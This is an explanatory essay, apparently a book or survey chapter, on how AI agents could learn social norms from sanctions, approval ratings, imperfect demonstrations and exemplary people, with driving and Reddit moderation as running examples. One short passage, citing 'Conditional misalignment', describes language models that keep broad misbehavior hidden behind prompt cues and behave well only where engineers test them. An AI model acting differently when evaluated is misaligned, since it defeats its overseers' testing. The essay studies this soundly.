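In most of the experiments β was twice α, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gained by punishing with it. Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one color, and they scored higher overall even after losing points to punishment. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from the zaps they had witnessed did better than agents without the classifier, but not as well as agents that received the public record.

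Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which none of their members preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who weren't planting, the classifiers learned that pattern and the extra reward reinforced it. The method reproduces whatever rule the group enforces through punishment, even an arbitrary one.

### Predicting punishment and understanding a rule

These agents resemble an observer in Hart's *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the next chapter of his book. The observer notes only what people do and which actions meet with hostility, and in time can predict trouble and may live comfortably among the group by avoiding it. Hart compares this to watching a traffic light and concluding only that cars will probably stop when it turns red, whereas the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Similarly, people who accept a rule see a violation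 as a reason for criticism, not just a sign that criticism is likely.

The difference matters most when punishment is unlikely. Someone who has bribed the police to ignore his failure to report for military service still has a duty to report. A robot that has learned only the odds of punishment would have no reason to follow a rule when nobody is watching. It could also infer duties that don't exist. Hart points out that you have no obligation to give a gunman your money, even though refusing is very dangerous.

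A learner can avoid these mistakes by treating reactions as evidence of what people think, as people themselves seem to do. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants learned when to reject unequal offers, such as a 30:70 split, from the feedback of a "Teacher". A model that infers the Teacher's preferences fit the participants' choices better than one that separately learns the value of accepting or rejecting each type of offer. Tan and Ong's model similarly treats the norm as a hidden cause of both the action and the rebuke.

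Hart's objection therefore counts against agents that only predict punishment, but not against every use of sanctions as evidence. But an agent that looks for the reasons behind people's reactions needs a good model of why they object and why they keep quiet.

### Costly enforcement and silence

Confronting a stranger takes effort and can be dangerous, so the worst violations may not attract the most criticism. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which strangers did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, either by confronting the violator or by refusing to help that person later. They worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious. A learner that judges a norm's importance by how often people enforce it could therefore underrate the most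 important norms.

The difficulty of speaking up also makes a rebuke better evidence of a norm, just as hunger makes walking past ripe apples better evidence of one. Someone who risks a quarrel over a tray probably cares what people do with trays. This helps a learner interpret rebukes but not silence, which could mean approval, fear, or that nobody saw.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents count every missed opportunity to punish as approval. Data from Reddit suggest how wrong this assumption can be. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) used classifiers to flag comments that might violate any of eight macro norms in 97 popular subreddits, then paid people to check them. Moderators had removed only about one in twenty violating comments in 2016–2017 and one in ten in December 2020.

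Some of that silence was approval, because certain subreddits deliberately allow comments that most others forbid, such as vulgar or sexualized ones. But moderators don't see every comment, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge, so they leave up some violations that they would have removed if they had seen them.

A learner can allow for this if it knows how often people enforce their norms. In the tray example, bystanders rebuke 30 percent of violations when the norm exists, so each silence lowers the odds of the norm by 29 percent, on top of the effect of the violation itself. If they rebuked only 5 percent, each silence would lower the odds by 3 percent, and the learner could almost ignore it. A rebuke would also be weaker evidence, because it would be only 2.5 times as likely with the norm as without it, rather than 15 times. But the learner can't work out the enforcement rate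 from a record of sanctions, because a handful of rebukes might come from a real norm that few people enforce or from a few people who complain when no norm exists.

Silence out of fear is harder to correct for because it may hide one side of a disagreement entirely. On most of the subreddits in the Reddit study, criticizing how the moderators run the forum is a violation. Moderators remove such comments, and other users may learn to keep similar opinions to themselves. A learner that takes silence as approval would then infer that everyone supports the moderators.

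Sanctions can also be missing because a norm works well. Chandrasekharan and colleagues use the term "passive norms" for rules that moderators have never had to enforce because nobody has broken them. For example, a subreddit might forbid television spoilers, but if nobody had ever posted one there, its classifier might not predict that the moderators would remove them. Vinitsky and colleagues had a related problem when their classifiers kept learning throughout training. The group's score rose and then collapsed, so they had to stop the classifiers from learning after an early stage. They suggest that once agents stopped misbehaving, the classifiers may have forgotten what to punish, so the bad behavior could return.

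Reactions are also not always independent judgments. In an experiment reported in *Nudging enforcers*, third parties could punish participants who had lied about the roll of a die. Their decisions depended partly on the lie and partly on what the researchers had told them other people did or approved of. People who punish or stay silent because others do add little evidence of their own, just like drivers who match one another's speed.

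### Blameless targets and unequal policing

People also punish those who have done nothing wrong. Chandrasekharan and colleagues first collected 4.6 million removed comments, of which more than a million were replies to other removed comments. Moderators often remove the replies along with the original comment, even if the replies are polite. The researchers knew this from talking to moderators and discarded the replies from their data. A machine that had only the record of removals could have classified each reply as a violation.

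In the berry game, agents sometimes zap each other to get at the food, and in the record this looks the same as enforcing a norm. A robot that believes whoever complains is also easy to mislead. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, the robot Baxter first refused one person's order to throw away another person's object, but threw it away when the person giving the order claimed to be the object's only owner.

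Misdirected punishment may fade if it hurts the punisher. In the simulations in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the game marked players who broke a taboo, and groups of agents first learned to punish unmarked players less. Punishing them hurt both sides, so the agents had no reason to continue. This reply is weaker where the punisher loses little or even gains. Removing a comment takes a moderator little effort, and zapping a rival can win an agent more berries.

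Another safeguard is to watch how people treat the critic. Shapiro suggests that if people don't criticize the critic, that is one sign they accept the criticism as legitimate. If other diners tell Casey to leave Bailey alone, the learner should give Casey's complaint less weight. But this check works only if people feel free to answer back, and on Reddit the moderators can remove their replies.

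Enforcement can be uneven even when every target has broken a rule. Park and colleagues found that moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove comments that were politically inflammatory, misogynistic or vulgar. A learner that judged by removal rates would conclude that misogynistic slurs are more acceptable than pornographic links, though moderators across most of Reddit enforce norms against both.

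The enforcers' own interests can also shape the list of norms. The eight macro norms in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) include a rule against criticizing moderators and one against opposing views about Donald Trump, which may be views for or against him depending on the subreddit. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert suggest that moderators remove comments with these opposing views because they derail discussions, not necessarily because everyone finds them abhorrent.

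Enforcement can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups of drivers speed equally often, but the police stop 10% of speeders from one group and 1% from the other. A classifier trained on the stops would predict ten times as much disapproval for the first group at the same speed. Removing group membership from the data might not help, because the neighborhood or the type of car could reveal it. An agent that punished drivers based on these predictions would continue the discrimination, and might do so more consistently than the police.

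The obvious correction is to compare sanctions with violations, as Park and colleagues did when they estimated what share of violating comments moderators removed. In the driving example, a speed sensor could count each group's violations. Most norms have no such sensor, so somebody has to judge which actions are violations without relying on the sanctions. Park and colleagues paid people to make those judgments about Reddit comments, but the eight norms they applied came from an analysis of what moderators had removed.

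## The view that demonstrations should be weighted by approval

Another way to find out which actions people accept is to ask them, as Park and colleagues did when they paid people to judge Reddit comments. Supporters of approval weighting would likewise ask people to rate the demonstrated actions. The agent would then learn from all the demonstrations but give more weight to the actions people rate as acceptable.

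Ratings alone would not be enough. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) describes an agent that learns without demonstrations and is rewarded according to people's ratings of how moral various actions are. On the 30 mph road, such an agent would drive at the speed people rated highest. If they rated 20 mph slightly above 30, it would always drive at 20, though nobody else does. Demonstrations keep the agent close to what people do. A demonstration by someone who drives 5 mph over the limit also shows them merging, yielding and parking.

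### The formula and the 30 mph road

The agent multiplies how often people take each action by a weight based on their approval:

new P(action) ∝ old P(action) × weight

It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose people rate their approval of driving at 35 mph as 0.2 and of driving at 30 mph as 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the new probability of speeding is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or 34 percent. Weighting roughly halves the speeding, but the agent still speeds on about one trip in three, although people clearly disapprove.

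The formula multiplies the odds of speeding, which are 7 to 3 in the record, by the ratio of the two ratings, which is 2 to 9. An engineer can strengthen the effect by squaring or cubing the ratings first, but a very common violation survives even that:

| Drivers who speed | Agent's speeding, ratings as given | Ratings squared | Ratings cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 34% | 10% | 2.5% |
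| 95% | 81% | 48% | 17% |

For speeding to fall below 5 percent on the original road without squaring or cubing the ratings, its approval rating must be less than about 2.3 percent of the rating for compliance. If compliance is rated 0.9, speeding must be rated below about 0.02. People might condemn drunk driving that strongly, but they rarely object so much to an extra 5 mph. Tolerated violations are therefore the most likely to survive weighting, because they are common and people disapprove of them only mildly.

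An agent could instead always take the action with the highest weighted probability. On this road it would drive at 30 on every trip. But if more than 82 percent of drivers sped, it would speed on every trip.

Weighting also does little to make an agent copy good conduct that is rare. If one passerby in 100 picks up a stranger's litter, and people rate picking it up at 0.95 and walking past at 0.5, the agent will pick up litter about 2 percent of the time.

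Proportional weighting therefore reduces the influence of a common violation but doesn't eliminate it. Only a cutoff does that, by giving zero weight to every action rated below a threshold, such as 0.5. Raising the ratings to ever higher powers comes close to a cutoff, but then most recorded actions have almost no influence on the agent.

### Weights that measure skill

Researchers developed this kind of weighting for demonstrators who make mistakes, rather than for demonstrators who break rules. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, give the example of learning basketball from videos of professional games, which include about 14 turnovers each. They assign an action a confidence score r, the probability that it came from an optimal demonstrator. By Bayes' rule,

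P(action | optimal) = r × P(action) / α

where α is the average confidence score over the whole record. This is the weighting formula again, and in the road example α would be 0.41.

Scoring every action would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues designed two methods that need scores for only a small share of them. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a program called a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrations, while the agent learns to behave in ways the discriminator can't distinguish from them.

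In two-step importance weighting, a classifier first learns from the scored actions to predict scores for the rest. The adversarial training then gives each demonstrated action influence in proportion to its score, so mistakes in the predicted scores carry over into the training. The adversarial variant, IC-GAIL, avoids this by not predicting scores. It mixes the agent's behavior with the poor behavior in the record, giving the agent's behavior the same share of the mixture that good behavior has in the record. It then trains the agent until the discriminator can't distinguish the mixture from the record. Since the poor part is the same in both, the agent's part must match the good part.

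Wu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated bodies that learn to move. A third of the demonstrations came from a fully trained program and the rest from two partly trained versions. A classifier scored 20 percent of the data in place of human raters. Both methods did far better than ordinary adversarial imitation, which treats all demonstrations alike. IC-GAIL learned more slowly but reached better results, close to those of the fully trained program in four tasks. The gains were smaller for a two-legged walker, perhaps because the scores contained too little information. Adding random errors to the scores did little harm, but the researchers did not test mistakes that all the raters share.

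Later methods need less from the raters. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns the weights from a ranking of just 5 percent of the demonstrations. The system imitates the demonstrations under provisional weights and infers a reward function from them. If this function puts the ranked demonstrations in the wrong order, the system adjusts the weights and tries again. It achieved the highest average score in all four settings, but its lead over the closest competitor was statistically significant in only two: a simulated reaching task and a real robot arm that moved a bottle around an obstacle.

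Some methods estimate quality from the demonstrations themselves, which is risky when violations are common. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) warn that one such method is likely to give higher confidence to poor demonstrations when they are the majority. If 70 percent of drivers on a road speed, the method could rate speeding as good driving.

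*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses differences between demonstrators, so good demonstrations do not have to be the majority. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, then uses the predictions to sort actions into two kinds and estimate how much of each kind every demonstrator contributed. In one test, only about 10 percent of the actions were optimal. The resulting agent scored 5,932 on a four-legged walking task, compared with 1,473 for the best of the other methods that learned from the mixed data and 5,542 for an agent trained only on the optimal actions. However, the researchers set one parameter to match the true share of optimal actions, which engineers would not normally know.

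This method can separate the two kinds of action but can't determine which is good, so its scores are sometimes reversed and an expert has to check a few actions. Pan and colleagues used five such checks and found that one worked about as well. With traffic data, the method might separate fast driving from slow driving, but people would still have to say which they approve of. A single split might not be enough, since a driver can keep to the speed limit but never signal.

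In the experiments by Wu, Zhang and Pan and their colleagues, "optimal" meant scoring well on the task. If the task is to arrive soon, the optimal driver may be the one who speeds. Replacing the confidence scores with approval ratings changes what the formula means. A confidence score of 0.2 for 35 mph means that one in five of the passages at that speed came from the optimal driver. That driver does sometimes go 35, and 34 percent is the correct estimate of how often. An approval rating of 0.2 means that people mostly object to driving at 35, which does not imply that a good driver would do so on 34 percent of trips. Bayes' rule justifies the weighting for skill but not for approval, so weighting by approval is only a rule of thumb that needs its own evidence.

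### What a cutoff costs

Another problem with dilution is that a lower average can hide a violation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied language models that misbehave in many ways after training on bad examples. Mixing in harmless examples lowered the overall rate of misbehavior, but certain cues in a prompt could still bring out the same broad misbehavior. Likewise, an agent that speeds on a third of its trips might keep to the limit on the roads where engineers test it and speed elsewhere.

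A cutoff at 0.5 would remove all the speeding from the record, along with 70 of the 100 passages. Applying the cutoff to moments rather than whole recordings would discard less. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) does this for robots that learn from motions they may be physically unable to perform. The system ignores each moment that falls below a feasibility threshold, and discards the whole recording only if the infeasible moments continue for too long. A driving agent could similarly ignore the stretches where someone sped and keep the rest of the trip.

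Research on language models gives some idea of how much discarding data harms performance. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39 percent of the sentences in a small training set were toxic or hateful. Removing them all significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. The harm therefore seems to have come from having less text, and would probably be greater for an agent that lost 70 percent of its data.

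An agent may also need to know about the behavior that a cutoff removes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a language model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while one trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent. They suggest that the second model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. Similarly, an agent that learned only from drivers who kept to the speed limit would have no examples of how to slow down safely after speeding. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and reports evidence for not filtering at all when training data is limited.

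### Tagging instead of discarding

Language models learn by imitating text, so they face the same problem as an agent that imitates drivers. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared weighting, a cutoff and a third option, tagging each piece of text as good or bad. They trained small models to avoid offensive language, avoid revealing personal information, and follow a style guide for Python code. These goals are closer to norms than the scores in the walking tasks are. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

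In the tagging method, called conditional training, a marker before each sentence shows whether its score reached a threshold. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker, and engineers then start its output with the marker for good text. On the road, the agent would estimate

P(action | situation, approved)

With the threshold at 0.5, every approved passage is at 30 mph, so an agent conditioned on approved behavior never speeds. It can still learn how people merge and brake from the other 70 passages.

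Tagging gave the best overall results. It cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, and the models remained about as capable on most tests. The cutoff also worked very well against unwanted text, but it reduced capability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Weighting each sentence by an exponential function of its score improved behavior only slightly and reduced capability significantly, even though Korbak and colleagues had tuned how strongly the scores affected the weights.

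These results need some caution because the same scorer rated the training text and the models' output, so the experiment could not detect norms that the scorer had missed or misunderstood. A model trained with tagging can also still produce the unwanted behavior. A program that searched for prompts to provoke bad output was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

Tags seem to work better if the model is trained on them from the start. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the trained model writes, it considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, the model complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 30 percent for a model that was trained on the tags only late in training.

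*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used tags on models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 124 million in the 2023 experiments. Another language model graded each document on qualities such as writing style, expertise and accuracy. The tagged models needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same performance, but this is again evidence about skill, not approval. When used without a high-quality tag, they performed much like ordinary models. A driving agent trained on tagged passages would probably also go back to speeding on about 70 percent of trips if its engineers left out the tag.

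Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the grades with short written critiques. This raised the average score across eight tests from 53.1 to 55.7, though results on some tests got worse. Critiques could be useful for learning norms because they can include reasons. An agent can learn more about when to slow down from "Too fast for a street with a school" than from a rating of 0.2.

### Who rates what

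Whichever method they use, engineers have to decide how much behavior each rating should cover. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) notes that weights can apply to single actions or whole recordings, and instead weights the subtasks within a recording. Rating whole trips takes the least work, but a low rating for speeding also counts against the driver's careful merging on the same trip. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) sets its weights to suppress short stretches of mistakes in otherwise useful demonstrations. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better on sentences and lines than on whole documents.

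However, smaller units can hide a violation. Whether a line of code breaks the Python style guide can depend on the lines before it. A clip of a car entering a gap doesn't show whether the driver had just passed a line of people waiting to merge.

Smaller units also require far more ratings. A program can supply them, as in *SARM* (2025), where a model produces the weights from video of a robot at work. For norms, such a program would first have to learn what people approve of, and any mistakes it made would affect every demonstration it rated.

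Raters can judge only what the record shows. A speed sensor doesn't record whether the driver was taking an injured passenger to the hospital or whether children were playing by the road. If raters saw only the speed, they would have to give every driver recorded at 35 mph the same rating, and the agent could not learn when going faster is acceptable.

The choice of raters matters too. Wu and colleagues argue that raters need not be able to do the task themselves, since basketball fans can recognize good play. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a cautious person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic person would. For norms, such differences can reflect conflicting interests. Suppose the rating of 0.2 for 35 mph is an average of 0.35 from drivers and 0.05 from people who live along the road, and both groups rate 30 mph at 0.9. The agent would speed on 48 percent of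 trips if it used only the drivers' ratings, and on 11 percent if it used only the residents' ratings. Engineers who choose the raters therefore partly choose the norm, even if every rating is sincere and unprejudiced.

Finally, engineers must convert people's ratings into weights. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 7 and give 35 mph a 2 and 30 mph a 6. If the ratings are used as weights, the agent speeds on 44 percent of trips. If the engineer first subtracts 1, so that the lowest rating has no weight, it speeds on 32 percent. The ratings can't be used to determine which conversion is right. Keeping only demonstrations that meet an approval cutoff avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the cutoff.

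## The view that agents should learn only from exemplary people

Rating every action takes a lot of work, and a rater who sees only one action may lack the context to judge it. Supporters of learning from exemplars (people whose conduct others consider good) would instead judge the people an agent learns from.

Whether this helps on the 30 mph road depends on who is speeding. If the 30 slower passages came from drivers who always keep to the limit, an agent that learned only from those drivers would never speed. If every driver speeds on seven trips in ten, the agent has no exemplary drivers to learn from. The sensor can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't identify drivers.

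Agents can also learn from exemplars good conduct that is rare, which they would barely learn through approval weighting. If one passerby in 100 always picks up strangers' litter, an agent that learns only from that person will pick it up too.

### Choosing data by who produced it

Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, objects to training machines on as much behavioral data as possible, because the resulting machines reflect the average behavior of a whole population. Engineers check their data for errors, gaps and duplicates, but not for the ethical quality of the behavior that produced it. Hagendorff would keep only data from the people who are most competent or "morally versed" for the task.

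To find them, Hagendorff looks to psychology and sociology for traits such as impulse control, emotional stability, concern for others, moral development and education. Software can already estimate many of these traits, with varying accuracy, from what people type, click and buy. Companies use such estimates for marketing, and Hagendorff would use them to select training data. The paper sketches several applications but doesn't test any of them:

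- **Cars.** Engineers would exclude or downgrade data from drivers whose traits predict crashes. These traits include aggressiveness and inexperience, but also being young or male, having a low income and having poor mental health. The preferred drivers react quickly, accelerate gently, follow at a proper distance and actively move their heads to watch the traffic.
- **Language.** A chatbot would learn mainly from text by skilled writers, or text that editors or peer reviewers have checked. Hagendorff accepts that everyday text makes a chatbot sound more natural, but it also contains more insults and discriminatory phrases.
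- **Search.** Search engines learn partly from which results people click. Users who search for extremist terms, visit low-quality websites or make many typing errors would have less influence on the rankings.

### Exemplars in virtue ethics

The idea of learning from exemplary people has roots in virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from the character of a good person rather than from duties or consequences. Aristotle held that people gain practical wisdom, the ability to act well in particular situations, through experience. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) think this view suits machine learning, which also relies on experience. They propose using inverse reinforcement learning to infer an exemplar's reward function, then training an agent to pursue it.

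The philosopher Linda Zagzebski bases ethics on exemplars in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). She thinks we can point to good people before we can define goodness, just as people could point to water before they knew its chemical composition. We identify exemplars as the people we still admire after reflection, and learn what virtue is by studying them. On this view, engineers could begin by asking whom people admire, without first agreeing on a list of traits like Hagendorff's.

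Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could choose its exemplars democratically. They consider using writings about historical figures, such as Plutarch's biographies or the Bible, but conclude these contain too little data and describe situations too unlike our own. Instead, they would record many people in a set of test situations. These people would not all be exemplary, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because they would know someone was recording them. This might work on the 30 mph road, where drivers would probably slow down if they knew about the sensor.

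### Tesla's "five-star Uber driver"

Tesla has tried something similar on a large scale with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a neural network that imitates human drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach* summarizes an account from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. By early 2023 the network had analyzed 10 million video clips, and Musk had told the staff who reviewed footage to train it on what "a five-star Uber driver would do". According to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023), staff graded the clips and Tesla used only those that resembled such driving.

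Because the staff graded clips rather than drivers, this was closer to an approval cutoff, with an imagined exemplar as the standard. That exemplar doesn't have to obey every traffic law. Passengers give five stars for a smooth and pleasant ride, and few would take off a star because the driver rolled slowly through a stop sign at an empty intersection.

During a test drive that Musk streamed in August 2023, Tesla's head of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only 0.5 percent of people actually stop at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* interprets the figure as the share of drivers who stop completely at every stop sign. If it instead means that drivers stop completely 0.5 percent of the time, Tesla would have to search about 200 ordinary clips to find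 one full stop.

Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla had introduced a "rolling stop" feature in an earlier version in October 2020. It decided to disable the feature in January 2022 after two meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall could affect an estimated 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022). The requirement to stop fully therefore came from the regulator, not from the drivers the system imitated. Even with the special training, the car in the 2023 demonstration slowed at one stop sign without stopping.

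The people who instruct the graders decide which rules an exemplary driver has to follow. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* reports that Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers. Managers allegedly told some of them to ignore signs that ban U-turns or right turns on red, so that the cars would drive more like people. More recently, five former workers told Reuters (2026) that clips regularly showed Tesla's Full Self-Driving software speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority.

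### Clean records and luck

To avoid relying on anyone's idea of a good driver, engineers might choose people who have never been seen breaking a rule. But a clean record can be luck. Suppose everyone breaks a rule at 10 percent of opportunities, and engineers have watched each person at 20 opportunities. Each person then has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of a clean record. Out of 1,000 people, about 122 would have clean records, and they would go on breaking the rule as often as everyone else.

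If the agent learns only from those 20 observations, it won't see any breaches of this rule, whether the records reflect luck or virtue. But engineers could get the same result by deleting the breaches, and keep 90 percent of the data instead of 12 percent. The reason to select people instead is the hope that they will also behave well later, or in ways that nobody checked, and a lucky record gives no reason to expect that.

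Selecting people with clean records works better when some people break the rule more often than others. Suppose half the population breaks the rule at 1 percent of opportunities and the other half at 10 percent. After 20 opportunities, about 82 percent of the careful half will have clean records, and they will make up 87 percent of the people selected. The selected group will break the rule at 2.2 percent of future opportunities, compared with 5.5 percent for the whole population. Longer records also help, because after 50 opportunities only 0.5 percent of the less careful half will still have clean records.

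When a violation is very common, people are unlikely to avoid it repeatedly by luck. If every driver independently sped on 70 percent of trips, the chance that a given driver would keep to the limit on 20 trips in a row would be about 1 in 29 billion. A driver who did so would almost certainly be unusually law-abiding, but engineers might find very few such people.

Short records are the most misleading. Someone who breaks a rule 10 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of a clean record after five opportunities to break it. Unless engineers judge everyone on the same number of opportunities, they will favor people who have rarely been in a position to break the rule.

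### Situations that exemplars don't meet

A driver who stays home when it snows will have no accidents in snow, but can't teach an agent to drive in it. Good drivers also prevent many emergencies by leaving plenty of room and slowing down early, so recordings of them contain few examples of what to do in an emergency.

Berberich and Diepold acknowledge that morally extreme situations are rare, so an agent learning in the real world would need a very long time to master them. Staging such situations could hurt people, while removing the danger would make them less realistic. They conclude that realistic simulations may be the best option. Exemplars could use a simulator to demonstrate what to do, but engineers would first need evidence that people who behave well in ordinary traffic also behave well in emergencies.

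Inferred goals carry over to new situations, but the situations missing from the record may be the ones that would reveal which goal a person has. One driver may stop for pedestrians out of concern for them and another to avoid a fine. Both will behave the same way until they meet a pedestrian where no fine is possible.

Exemplars may also have abilities that the agent lacks. Hagendorff's preferred drivers have quick reactions, so a car that reacts more slowly might be unsafe if it follows other cars as closely as they do. Attention is another such ability. In an example from Berberich and Diepold, an elderly woman boards a bus where every seat is taken. Deciding to offer her a seat is easy, but a passenger has to notice her first. A recording of the passenger standing up doesn't show what the passenger noticed.

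### Reputation and status

People can admire someone without knowing how that person behaves in private. One of Zagzebski's examples of an exemplar is Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, a year after Vanier's death, L'Arche published an inquiry that concluded he had manipulated at least six women into sexual relationships. Zagzebski requires admiration to survive reflection, but admirers can't reflect on behavior they don't know about.

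Another problem with choosing people by their traits is that some of Hagendorff's criteria measure social status. A careful driver with a low income could have less influence on what an agent learns because other people with low incomes have more crashes. Someone who makes typing errors may have dyslexia or be writing in a second language. Hagendorff notes that people largely inherit their social position and that injustice can affect it, but still treats education as a sign of good data.

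Hagendorff replies that some biases are legitimate. Firefighters need to lift heavy weights, so a fire service may test for strength even if more men than women pass. The same reasoning could justify selecting drivers with quick reactions, which safe driving requires, but not selecting them by income, which is only statistically associated with safety. Engineers who have recordings of someone's driving can judge the driving directly.

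Hagendorff also replies that mistakes about individuals matter little, because the agent learns from the combined data of many people. That is true if the mistakes are random. But if engineers systematically exclude lower-income drivers, the agent will learn less about conditions those drivers encounter more often, such as badly maintained roads.

Hagendorff answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that developers already build values into software without asking the people it affects, so they should at least choose those values carefully and publish their criteria. Hagendorff concedes that the tracking violates privacy, and notes that the proposal requires no new kinds of tracking but calls this "a weak excuse". Engineers could reduce the intrusion by using anonymous, combined data, but they would first have to link each person's traits to that person's behavior.

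### Do ethicists behave better?

Professional ethicists might seem to be natural exemplars. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could compare the answers with observed behavior.

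The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral views, but an earlier draft of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), found no issue on which they behaved significantly better than both other groups. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 60 percent of ethicists called regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of other professors. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal.

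Evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports also suggests that ethicists behave no better than others. *Ethicists' behavior not more moral, study finds* (Miller, 2013) reports that ethicists were no more likely than other professors to answer emails from students. In another study by Schwitzgebel and Rust, described by Inside Higher Ed, people who worked with ethicists did not generally say that ethicists behaved better than others. *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (Open Culture, 2019) describes a replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, which again found no difference on most issues, although the ethicists reported eating less meat.

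Schwitzgebel and Rust warn in their overview, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, that people describe themselves too favorably in surveys, and that the behavior researchers can observe directly, such as conduct at conferences, may not be typical. Most of the studies' measures also concern everyday duties rather than serious wrongs. Despite these limits, the results are a good reason not to choose demonstrators for their knowledge of ethics. An ethicist who condemns eating meat but eats it is a poor demonstrator on that point, but might be a good rater of other people's conduct.

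### Different exemplars for different tasks

The ethicists' behavior matched their views more closely than the other two groups' did on voting, but less closely on charity. This suggests choosing exemplars separately for each domain, as Hagendorff does by looking for people who are competent at a particular task. A household robot could learn table manners from one group and how to care for the sick from another. It is also easier to tell whether someone drives well than whether they are a good person.

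Even a single domain, such as driving, covers many norms. Suppose one driver in ten is exemplary at keeping to the speed limit, one in ten at signaling and one in ten at yielding. If these habits are independent, only one driver in 1,000 is exemplary at all three. Engineers could choose different exemplars for each habit, but habits from different people may not fit together. A driver who brakes late and gently is safe only with a long following distance. An agent that copied this braking but learned following distance from someone else might follow too closely to stop in time.

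Another reply is to estimate from the demonstrations themselves who is good at what. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for doing this. The system learned how to act while also estimating how skilled each demonstrator was, without any ratings. It allowed a person's skill to vary with the situation, so it could learn from someone's strengths and discount the same person's weaknesses. It did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 test settings, which included chess, grid puzzles and robot tasks.

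The method assumes that less skilled people act more randomly, which is reasonable for chess but not for speeding. Drivers who always drive at 35 mph are as consistent as drivers who always drive at 30, so this method too could mistake speeding for skill where most people speed.

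## The view that no record of human behavior is enough

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that no fact about people can tell an agent what it ought to do, not even sanctions, approval ratings or the conduct of admired people, which may be better evidence of norms than a count of actions. They want engineers to supply at least some norms directly, as moral principles, laws or written instructions. On the 30 mph road, the agent would set its speed by the sign, or by a principle about endangering others, whatever the sensor had recorded.

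### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, start from the old philosophical principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Their example of an argument that violates it is "Few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical." The premise may be true, but the conclusion is a moral claim that the premise doesn't contain. A valid argument can't add anything to its premises, so one with a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise.

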